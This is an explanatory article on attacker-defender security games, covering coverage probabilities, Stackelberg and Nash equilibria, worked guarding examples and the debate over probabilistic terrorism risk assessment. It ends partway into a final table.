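# Attacker–defender security games: computing a defence against adversaries who know it and adapt

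## What is an attacker–defender security game?

A security game is a mathematical model of a guarding problem. One player, the defender, has more places to protect than guards. The other player, the attacker, picks one of those places to strike. Either player can be an organisation, such as a police force or a terrorist group. The attacker can watch the defender for weeks before choosing, so he could learn from a fixed routine which places will be unguarded. Defenders in these models therefore randomise where they place their guards, and most of the research is about how to choose the probabilities.

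An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* sorts the applications into three groups. The oldest covers infrastructure (airports, ports, trains and flights). The second covers forests, fisheries and wildlife, where the attackers are poachers and illegal loggers. The third covers opportunistic crime, such as phone snatching on a metro.

### Targets, resources and strategies

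Targets are the places or things worth protecting. A resource is anything the defender can assign to protect them, such as a guard, a dog team, a patrol boat or an audit. Some resources cover several targets. An air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) assigns resources to schedules, which are sets of targets that one resource can cover at once. An outbound flight and its return form a schedule of size two. At Los Angeles International Airport, the dog teams are interchangeable and each covers a single terminal, so every schedule there has size one.

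A pure strategy is one definite choice, which is a target for the attacker and an assignment of all the resources for the defender, such as one dog team in terminal 3 and the other in terminal 7. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The defender draws one assignment from this distribution each day or shift, and may keep the same distribution for months.

What matters most to the attacker is the coverage probability of each target t, written c_t, which is the chance that the day's draw protects t. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example with three targets and two possible deployments, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the coverage probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They add up to two because each deployment covers two targets. Coverage of 1, 0 and 1 also adds up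 to two, but no mixed strategy can produce it because both deployments cover target 2.

### Four payoffs per target

Each target comes with four numbers, two for each player:

- U_d^c(t) is the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes t while a resource covers it.
- U_d^u(t) is the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes t while it is uncovered.
- U_a^c(t) and U_a^u(t) are the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases.

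The game is a security game if covering a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, so that U_d^c(t) > U_d^u(t) and U_a^u(t) > U_a^c(t) for every target t. The defender's payoff can be negative in both cases, as long as it is higher when the target is covered.

Given the coverage probability, each player's expected payoff from an attack on t is a weighted average:

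expected payoff = c_t × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c_t) × (payoff if uncovered)

With the defender's two payoffs this gives her expected payoff, written U_d(t), and with the attacker's two it gives his, U_a(t).

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of a target's payoffs. An attack gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10 if the target is covered, and −20 and 30 if it isn't. If the defender covers the target half the time, the expected payoff of an attack is −7.5 for her and 10 for the attacker. If she covers it three quarters of the time, the expected payoffs are −1.25 and 0.

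The two players' payoffs in that sample don't cancel, so it isn't a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, points out that fare-dodging on a metro is naturally zero-sum, because the operator gains the fine an evader pays and loses the fare an evader keeps. Terrorism fits less well, because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value, which may not matter much to the defender.

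A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. The attacker can find one easily by computing U_a(t) for every target and choosing the target with the highest value.

### An example with four targets

Take a zero-sum game with one guard and four targets, A, B, C and D. The guard can stand at any one of them.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
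|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The guarded payoffs are all zero, so the attacker's expected payoff at each target is the target's value times the chance that the guard is elsewhere: U_a(t) = (1 − c_t) × value. With a single guard, the four coverage probabilities add up to at most 1.

Suppose the defender tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to send the guard to A or B. The attacker can then expect 5 at A, 3 at B, 4 at C and 2 at D. His best response is to strike A, so the defender loses 5 on average. She wants to choose the odds that make her average loss as small as possible.

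Both expected payoffs are linear functions of the coverage probabilities, so linear programming is common in this field. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns, and standard software solves large ones quickly. Theorists usually call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every member of a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general algorithm.

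Xu measures a game's size by its number of targets, because the number of possible deployments grows very quickly. Ten identical guards and thirty targets allow about 30 million deployments, so a method that has to list them all becomes impractical even for fairly small games.

### What the attacker knows, and when

The order of events is part of the definition:

1. The defender settles on a mixed strategy.
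2. The attacker watches, and learns the probabilities.
3. The attacker chooses a target.
4. The defender draws the day's deployment, and the attack succeeds or fails.

So the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not which deployment will be drawn. A burglar, for example, may know that a patrol car passes a given street one night in three, but not whether it will pass tonight. Xu justifies this assumption on the grounds that the attacker has to prepare before the defender samples the actual deployment. If the attacker could see the deployment first, randomising would achieve nothing, since in the four-target game he would strike the best unguarded target.

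The attacker needs to know only the coverage probabilities and his own payoffs, but the defender needs to know his payoffs as well as her own, because she has to predict where he will attack. If the attacker can't observe the coverage at all, for example because the officers are in plain clothes, the players are in effect moving at the same time, which may call for a different solution.

### Where the model came from

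The defender is a leader, who moves first, and the attacker is a follower, who observes and responds. This structure comes from economics. In a 1934 book, Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival sees it and adjusts. The book appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). Many authors still call the model described here a "Stackelberg security game".

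The inspection game is a second precursor. In it, an inspector with a limited number of visits checks whether someone is keeping a promise they would profit from breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the arms-control problems of the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) examines how to spread a few inspections over a larger number of events.

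The smallest interesting case of Dresher's game has two days, one inspection, and an inspectee who will cheat at most once. The inspector gets +1 if she catches a violation and −1 if she misses one. She inspects on day one with probability p.

If the inspectee waits, he can cheat safely on day two whenever she has already used her visit, so her average loss is p. If he cheats on day one, she loses 1 with probability 1 − p and gains 1 with probability p, an average loss of 1 − 2p. Her worst-case average loss is smallest when the two losses are equal, at p = 1/3. The general formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same answer.

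Maschler (1966) introduced commitment to this literature in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, which allowed the inspector to announce her mixed strategy in advance. Von Stengel shows that when a caught violation harms both sides, an inspector who can commit to her randomised schedule does better than one who can't, because commitment leads the inspectee to act legally as long as any inspections remain.

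Search games, in which a hider chooses a location and a searcher with limited resources tries to find him, are more distantly related. In *Search Games*, Hohzaki (2016) traces nearly all of them to search theory, which grew out of British air defence and the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues formally defined security games in a 2009 paper. Their main step was to describe the defender's strategy by its coverage probabilities alone, since nothing else about it affects the payoffs when the attacker strikes one target. The definition is still used. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) includes a security game in which the attacker's payoff is a reward minus a term proportional to the chance of protection.

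### What the basic model assumes

The simplicity of the formulas rests on a handful of assumptions.

- There is one attacker, and he strikes one target, once. A single attack ends the game.
- Only the struck target counts. Sinha, Fang and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Security Games*, single this out as a key assumption of many of the models: payoffs depend on which target the attacker hits and whether it was covered, and on nothing else. Where the other guards were standing makes no difference.
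- Protection is complete, and a second guard at the same target adds nothing. This one is easy to relax. If a guard at A stopped only 80 per cent of attacks, the attacker's guarded payoff there would be 2 instead of 0.
- Each side knows both sides' payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues call this "at best an approximation of the truth". It is also hard to check from outside. According to *GUARD* (2025), researchers can rebuild patrol routes from maps, but the target values behind published security games remain inaccessible to them.
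- The attacker knows the coverage probabilities exactly.
- The attacker strikes wherever his expected payoff is highest, and cares about nothing except that average.

The last assumption has a large effect on where the attacker strikes. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) compares attackers with different attitudes to risk in simulations with ten wildlife targets. An attacker who cares only about the average outcome always attacks a single target. As he becomes more risk-averse, he spreads his attacks, until in the simpler version of the game no target draws more than about 17.5 per cent of them on average.

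The modeller can add a dummy target that represents not attacking, so giving the attacker that option needs no new theory.

### What it leaves out

Real defenders often face more than one attacker. Several poachers may be active at once, and they return month after month, so the game continues after a snare is set, and the defender can revise her patrols as reports come in. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) covers a version in which the defender faces several attackers in each round, each with a private type and an attack intensity.

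The basic model also has no sequence of moves once the attack begins. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models one. The attacking drones fly from place to place over a city with limited battery and payload, and may strike several times. A drone reveals its position when it first strikes, and the defender can then move her own drones in response. A strategy in this game is a rule for reacting to every situation that might arise, which makes it much larger than a list of coverage probabilities.

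The values of targets can also depend on each other. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) includes an example with a 20-node network, where the damage from an attack is the drop in a measure of how well connected the network is. The damage is 39 if either node 1 or node 2 is lost, but 238 if both are, because together they keep the network connected. For nodes 3 and 4, the damage is 75 each and 142 together.

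A defender who adds up the nodes' separate values puts nodes 1 and 2 at 78 and nodes 3 and 4 at 150. If she can protect only one pair at a time, she will guard nodes 3 and 4 about 66 per cent of the time. With the true values, she should guard nodes 3 and 4 only 37 per cent of the time and nodes 1 and 2 the rest of the time.

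## Why do fixed rules fail against an attacker who adapts?

In the earlier game with one guard and four targets, A, B, C and D are worth 10, 6, 4 and 2 to the attacker, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. She could keep the guard at A, the most valuable target, or divide the guard's time among all four, either equally or in proportion to their values. The table gives the attacker's expected payoff at each target under these three rules and under the equilibrium mix, which sets the odds of guarding each target to minimise her average loss. The attacker knows the rule and strikes where his expected payoff is highest, so her average loss is the largest number in the row.

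| Rule | A | B | C | D | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal time | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Time in proportion to value | 5.45 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 1.82 | 5.45 |
| Equilibrium mix | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 2 | 3.87 |

If the guard never leaves A, the attacker goes to B and takes 6. Any other fixed post is worse, because it leaves A open and the attacker takes 10.

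Equal time leaves each target unguarded three days in four, so the attacker strikes A and expects to gain 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. This is the most random rule possible, yet it does worse than always guarding A. The proportional rule guards each target with probability proportional to its value. The values add up to 22, so the guard is at A with probability 10/22, and the attacker expects 10 × 12/22 = 5.45 from striking it. Even a coin toss between A and B does better than all three rules, with an expected loss of 5.

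The equilibrium mix guards A with probability 19/31, B with 11/31 and C with 1/31. The attacker then expects 10 × 12/31 at A, 6 × 20/31 at B and 4 × 30/31 at C. All three come to 120/31, or about 3.87.

D gets no guard. An attacker who can expect 3.87 elsewhere would not attack a target worth 2, so guarding it would prevent nothing. It would also take coverage away from other targets. If the defender moved five percentage points of coverage from A to D, the attacker could expect about 4.37 at A. C is worth 4, slightly more than 3.87, so it gets the guard one day in 31.

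### Minimising the attacker's best option

In general, the defender should choose the coverage probabilities that make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In this game, that means minimising the largest (1 − c_t) × value across all targets, where c_t is the probability that target t is covered.

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee against any attack equals the largest average gain the attacker can guarantee against any defence. This number is called the value of the game.

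The equilibrium of the four-target game can be checked by hand. Suppose the attacker strikes A with probability 6/31, B with 10/31 and C with 15/31. If the guard is at A, the attacker expects 6 × 10/31 from B and 4 × 15/31 from C, a total of 120/31, or about 3.87. He expects the same total if the guard is at B or C, and more if the guard is at D. No defence can therefore hold this attacker below 120/31, and the defender's equilibrium mix holds every attacker to that amount or less. The two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone.

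The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample with one guard and three targets that appeal equally to the attacker but matter differently to the defender. The defender minimises the attacker's best payoff by guarding each target a third of the time, but she maximises her own worst payoff by guarding them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

A strategy's exploitability is the amount that an opponent who knows the strategy can gain above the value of the game. Here it is 3.63 for equal time, 2.13 for always guarding A, 1.58 for the proportional rule and zero for the equilibrium mix.

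Exploitability is a worst-case measure, so it can be a poor guide against an opponent who doesn't adapt. If the attacker always struck A out of habit, a guard who never left A would stop every attack, while the equilibrium mix would still lose 3.87 on average. Natural hazards don't adapt either. If lightning is equally likely to strike any of the four targets, and a guard there prevents the damage, keeping the guard at A gives an average loss of (6 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3, compared with 3.40 for the equilibrium mix.

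In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the problem of protecting sites against chance and against an adversary, assuming a divisible budget with linear effects. The best policy against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of proportional allocation.

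### The dispute over risk scoring

Many security agencies start from a formula instead of a game. The formula multiplies three estimates, which practitioners call threat, vulnerability and consequence:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × loss if it succeeds

This approach, generally called probabilistic risk assessment, comes from the safety analysis of engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. Experts supply the probability of attack as an input.

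In the four-target game, an analyst might expect the attacker to choose targets in proportion to their value. The expected loss would then be 4.55 at A, 1.64 at B, 0.73 at C and 0.18 at D. The guard goes to A, and the analyst predicts that the remaining loss will average 2.55. But the attacker sees the guard and attacks B instead, so the actual loss is 6.

The analyst could revise the estimate and send the guard to B, but the attacker would then return to A. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, prove that this cycle may never end. In their example, a defender has one perfect sensor and an attacker has two routes. He gains 3 if he gets through and loses 1 if the sensor catches him. He prefers whichever route has no sensor, and she would then prefer to have put the sensor there. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable, though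 a stable pair of mixed strategies always exists.

The dispute in the United States was over the Department of Homeland Security's use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. In a report, the National Academies recommended better models of intelligent adversaries. They also pointed out that red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, reveals weaknesses but doesn't directly help with choosing between kinds of defence.

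Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They considered expected loss a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, a natural hazard or an engineered system.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed that last claim. Their simplest objection is that an attacker who learns an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He carries out the one in the middle, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen.

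Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker may also learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, an attacker has a strong plan with a 60 per cent chance of success and a weak plan with a 30 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or the toll of both to 200,000. The strong plan looks like the better choice for the attacker, so the standard analysis spends the whole budget on defending against it.

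Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the strong plan will work. It will work six times in ten, and he uses it then and the weak plan otherwise. Defending only against the strong plan saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invent a record of two types of attack, called X and Y here, in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

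| Successful attacks | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type Y attacks work about twice as often as type X attacks for both groups. Type X appears four times as dangerous in the totals because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens her protection against X and the attackers switch to Y, their success rate roughly doubles.

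Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities the attacker might plausibly be acting on, then minimising the largest expected loss over that list. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies a similar criterion to bioterrorism, with a model that divides a limited budget to minimise the maximum risk.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of attack, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim.

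Their logic is right, but the numbers in their examples are invented, so the examples show that the formula can mislead but not how often. Ezell's worry about scale is also fair, since games with many targets and deployments are hard to solve.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts can forecast. Ezell cited a US military early-warning system for political crises, which had targets of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system which found that naive models could come close to those targets, largely by predicting that current conditions would continue. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. This is good evidence against relying on headline accuracy, though the forecasts were of political crises, not terrorist attacks.

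Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied both kinds of method to the same example problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating the attacker's choices directly is a complex judgement, particularly because he adapts to the defence. Methods that model his decision break that judgement into parts and show how the risk shifts when the defence changes.

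According to some later work, analysts don't have to choose between the two camps. Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, blame the failures on poor practice and treat both scoring systems and game models as approximations to the same Bayesian ideal. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, calculate the attack probabilities within the model for attackers who adapt, and take them as given for those who don't.

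A game still needs expert judgement, because somebody has to estimate what each target is worth to the attacker. Its advantage is that these values, unlike the probability of attack, may stay the same when the guards move. They can still change, though, because some hackers enjoy breaking into the most secure system they can find, and better protection makes a target more attractive to them.

### Dividing a budget among sites

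Economists and political scientists reached similar conclusions with a different model, in which the defender divides a budget among sites before the attacker chooses one. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out the best division in four settings. In the simplest, money spent at one site has no effect on the others. In the other three, the defender can also pay for border security or intelligence that protects every site, faces a threat that is partly natural (such as disease), or is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

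Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences. They find that leaving a site undefended is sometimes best, as with target D, and that the defender may prefer a site to be more vulnerable even if she could make it safer for free.

Extra protection can increase the defender's loss when she and the attacker value the sites differently. Suppose she would lose 10 from a successful attack on site A and 2 from one on site B, and that attacks would succeed 50 per cent of the time at A and 60 per cent of the time at B. The attacker values the sites equally, so he attacks B and she loses 1.2 on average. If she cuts his chance of success at B to 40 per cent, he switches to A and her average loss rises to 5. In a zero-sum game, extra protection never raises her loss.

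*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an earlier and less technical account of the same model, applies it to US security grants. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the money for terrorism preparedness, so about 40 per cent of the total went out in equal shares regardless of risk. A separate programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier argues that spending too much on low-risk places wastes money and can push attacks towards places where they would do more harm.

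### When a fixed defence is best

The defender doesn't need to randomise how she divides the money in any of the budget models just described. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who allocates her budget before the attack always has the same best strategy, a fixed division that minimises the attacker's best payoff, even though the game isn't zero-sum.

The defender randomises because she can't split a guard between targets as she could split money. If she could buy barriers that stopped 61 per cent of attacks at A, 35 per cent at B and 3 per cent at C, she would get the result of the equilibrium mix without drawing lots.

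A fixed defence is best when there are enough guards to cover every target worth attacking. The next table shows the defender's average loss in the four-target game as the number of guards grows.

| Guards | Best fixed posts | Best random mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

One guard on a random schedule does slightly better than two at fixed posts, and two on a random schedule do slightly better than three at fixed posts. The advantage disappears with four guards. It would disappear with three if making an attack reduced the attacker's payoff by more than 2, because D would no longer be worth attacking.

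A fixed post is also best when one target remains the most attractive to the attacker even with the guard there. If a guard at A stopped only 30 per cent of attacks, the attacker would still expect to gain 7 there, compared with 6 at B, so the guard should always stay at A.

### What randomising costs

The equilibrium mix leaves A unguarded on about 39 per cent of days, and the defender loses the full 10 if A is attacked on one of those days. Keeping the guard at A every day limits the loss to 6. A defender who cares more about the worst outcome than about the average could reasonably prefer the fixed post, and might also find it easier to justify at an inquiry.

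Randomising leaves the defender worse off if the attacker learns the day's draw. An attacker who saw each roster would take 10 whenever the guard was away from A and 6 otherwise. The defender would then lose 7.55 on average, compared with 6 if she never randomised.

She also has to follow the draws she doesn't like. One day in 31, the mix sends the guard to C and leaves both A and B open, and she might be tempted to overrule it. Always sending the guard to A on those days would look like an improvement, but C would then never be protected. An attacker who noticed could take 4 there instead of 3.87, which is a small loss in this game.

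A defender can't assign some resources by an independent random draw each day. As Kiekintveld and colleagues point out, an air marshal's next flight has to leave from where the last one landed, with enough time to make the connection, so the defender has to randomise over whole itineraries.

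## Should the defender assume that the attacker knows the defence?

In the four-target game, the defender's best odds are the same whether or not the attacker can learn them. This holds in every zero-sum game, but in the many security games that aren't zero-sum, what the attacker knows can change both the best defence and how well it works. Game theorists use Nash equilibrium when neither player sees the other's strategy before choosing their own, and strong Stackelberg equilibrium when the attacker sees the defender's.

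### Two definitions of equilibrium

Write x for the defender's mixed strategy and a for the attacker's, with expected payoffs U_d(x, a) and U_a(x, a). The pair (x, a) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing alone:

- U_d(x, a) ≥ U_d(x′, a) for every other defence x′.
- U_a(x, a) ≥ U_a(x, a′) for every other attack a′.

In a Stackelberg game the attacker sees x before he acts, so his strategy is a rule g that gives a response g(x) to every possible defence. A defence x* and a rule g form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if three conditions hold:

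- For every x, g(x) is a best response to x.
- If several responses tie for best, g(x) is the one that gives the defender the most.
- U_d(x*, g(x*)) ≥ U_d(x, g(x)) for every x.

When the defender considers changing her defence, she takes the attack as fixed in a Nash equilibrium but expects the attacker to react in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) illustrates the difference with a small game. The leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

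| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from U than from D, whatever the follower does. If the two move at the same time, she plays U, he plays L, and she gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If she can commit to D before he moves, he prefers R and she gets 3.

She does better still by committing to a mixture. If she plays U 49 per cent of the time and D 51 per cent, the follower expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R. He chooses R, and she gets 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49. Playing U 49.9 per cent of the time gives her 3.499, and her payoff keeps rising as that share approaches 50 per cent.

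At exactly half, the follower is indifferent between L and R. The leader gets 3.5 if he plays R but only 1.5 if he plays L. If he played L, she would have no best strategy, because she could improve on any mix below half by moving closer to it. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium avoids this by assuming that he plays R, which makes the even mix optimal.

The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen R, the leader would rather always play U and get 4. A follower who expected that would play L.

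### What commitment is worth

A leader who can commit never does worse than in her best Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to the strategy she plays there. The follower's equilibrium response is already a best response to that strategy, and if he has several best responses, he picks the one that is best for her.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the comparison to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player gains by disobeying. A traffic light plays a similar role at a junction by signalling to each of two drivers whether to stop or go.

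Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, give a short proof that the leader does not need the mediator. For each recommendation the follower might hear, the leader's actions have some distribution, and obeying is a best response to that distribution. The leader's payoff is an average over the recommendations, so at least one of them gives her the average or more. She can commit to the distribution that goes with that recommendation and do at least as well without the mediator.

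A defender who commits first usually has to randomise to do strictly better than in every Nash equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in non-degenerate games, those without accidental ties, an optimal commitment to a pure strategy is already part of a Nash equilibrium. If it weren't, some other strategy would give her a higher payoff against the same response. She could then mix in a little of that strategy without changing the response, so the pure commitment wouldn't have been optimal.

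### When the defender doesn't need to know

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games with a single attack, the defender does not need to know whether the attacker is watching.

The first step is to replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum without changing her Nash strategies. When she places a guard, she weighs each target by the chance of an attack there multiplied by what a guard would save. If the saving at a target doubles and the chance of an attack halves, her decision stays the same, so suitable attack probabilities can offset any change in her payoffs.

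It follows that every Nash defence keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, and that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any Nash defence and any Nash attack together form an equilibrium. In many other games, equilibria are not interchangeable. For example, two drivers heading towards each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

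If every resource that can be scheduled to cover a set of targets can also be scheduled to cover any part of that set, then every strong Stackelberg defence is also a Nash defence.

To see why, suppose a Stackelberg defence let the attacker get a higher payoff than necessary. The defender could then add coverage to every target in the attack set, the set of targets tied for most attractive, while keeping them tied and ahead of the rest. The attacker would choose among the same targets, but they would be better guarded, so the defender would gain. The original defence therefore couldn't have been optimal. The condition on schedules lets resources skip targets, which ensures that the defender can achieve the coverage she needs.

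The dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport, which each cover a single terminal, meet the condition, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

Even when the defender's best defence is the same whether or not the attacker sees it, she can do better if he does. Suppose that in the four-target game the defender loses 1 instead of 4 from a successful attack on C, and the attacker's payoffs stay the same. Her best odds are the same as before, whether or not he can see them.

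If the attacker can't observe the defence, then in the Nash equilibrium he attacks A with probability 3/38, B with 5/38 and C with 30/38, and the defender loses 1.58 on average. If he can observe it, she moves a little coverage from C to A and B. He then strictly prefers to attack C, and her average loss falls to about 0.97.

### When it matters

Korzhyk and colleagues also give a game in which the two defences differ. One guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, but never one target alone.

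| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never strikes target 3 or 4, because he can always get a payoff of at least 3 at target 2. If he can't see the defence, guarding targets 3 and 4 achieves nothing, so the guard stays with the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

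If the attacker can see the defence, the defender covers the first pair of targets only half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by striking target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The days the guard spends at targets 3 and 4 help the defender by making target 1 more attractive to the attacker.

The defences can also differ when the attacker strikes several targets at once, even if each guard covers just one. Another of their examples has three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, so a guard there barely reduces the loss from an attack. Attacks on targets 2 and 3 each lose the defender 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

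When the attacker can see the odds that each target is guarded, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time. This is just enough to send both attacks to the other targets, and she loses 5 on average. When he can't see the odds, guarding target 1 doesn't deter him, so she splits the guard's time between targets 2 and 3. He always hits target 1, and she loses 12.5 on average.

An experiment measured how often the Stackelberg defence is not also a Nash defence, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three attacks, it was common across a wide range of settings. The payoffs were random rather than drawn from real cases, but the contrast suggests that the number of attacks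 matters much more than the shape of the schedules.

For the remaining cases, they propose a larger game in which the attacker sees the defender's odds with probability p_obs and otherwise sees nothing. The defender must choose her odds without knowing whether the attacker will see them. If p_obs is 1, this is the Stackelberg game, and if it is 0, the players in effect move at the same time. For values in between, the best defence may be neither the Stackelberg defence nor the Nash defence. But if a Stackelberg defence is also a Nash defence, it remains an equilibrium defence at every value of p_obs.

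Even a small probability, p_obs, that the attacker observes the defence can be enough to give the defender a reason to keep her commitment. In the game with two pairs of targets, suppose the attacker expects the guard to cover the first pair half the time and so strikes target 1. The defender gets 9.5 if she keeps to those odds. If she secretly guards the first pair every day, she gets 10 against an attacker who hasn't observed this, but −2 against one who has, because he switches to target 2. Deviating is better for her only if 10(1 − p_obs) − 2p_obs is more than 9.5, which requires p_obs to be below 1/24, or about 4 per cent.

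### Can the attacker really watch?

The usual argument for assuming that the attacker observes the defence is that the defender can build a reputation for choosing her actions with particular probabilities. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that she can do this because she has to act every day, while the attacker can watch for as long as he likes before striking.

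This argument is weaker when officers wear plain clothes, when surveillance is expensive or risky, or when the defender tries to keep her methods secret. Korzhyk and colleagues accept that an attacker in such cases may act without first observing the defence. They cite a terrorist manual, published by the US Department of Justice in 2001, as evidence that planners collect much of their information from public sources. The manual is evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that anyone worked out the odds of meeting a patrol.

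Their better reply is that the alternative, a Nash equilibrium, requires more of the attacker. He has to know the defender's payoffs as well as his own to work out what she will do without seeing it.

Bagwell argued in 1995 that committing to a pure strategy may lose its value if the follower observes the commitment with some noise. Van Damme and Hurkens, and Huck and Müller, later found that the leader keeps her advantage if she can commit to a mixed strategy. Morgan and Várdy studied followers who have to pay to observe the leader's commitment.

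Keeping the odds secret doesn't obviously help the defender. Her payoff in a Nash equilibrium is never higher than her payoff from commitment, so in these models hiding the odds helps her only if the attacker guesses them wrongly. In the example with two simultaneous attacks, hiding them raises her loss from 5 to 12.5.

Often the attacker can see part of the defence, such as uniformed patrols but not undercover officers. Conitzer models this by grouping together the leader's strategies that look the same from outside. She can build a reputation for how often she plays each group, because outsiders can check it. Within a group she can't, so she has to play whatever is best for her there, given what the follower does. His example has four strategies for the leader and two for the follower:

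| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
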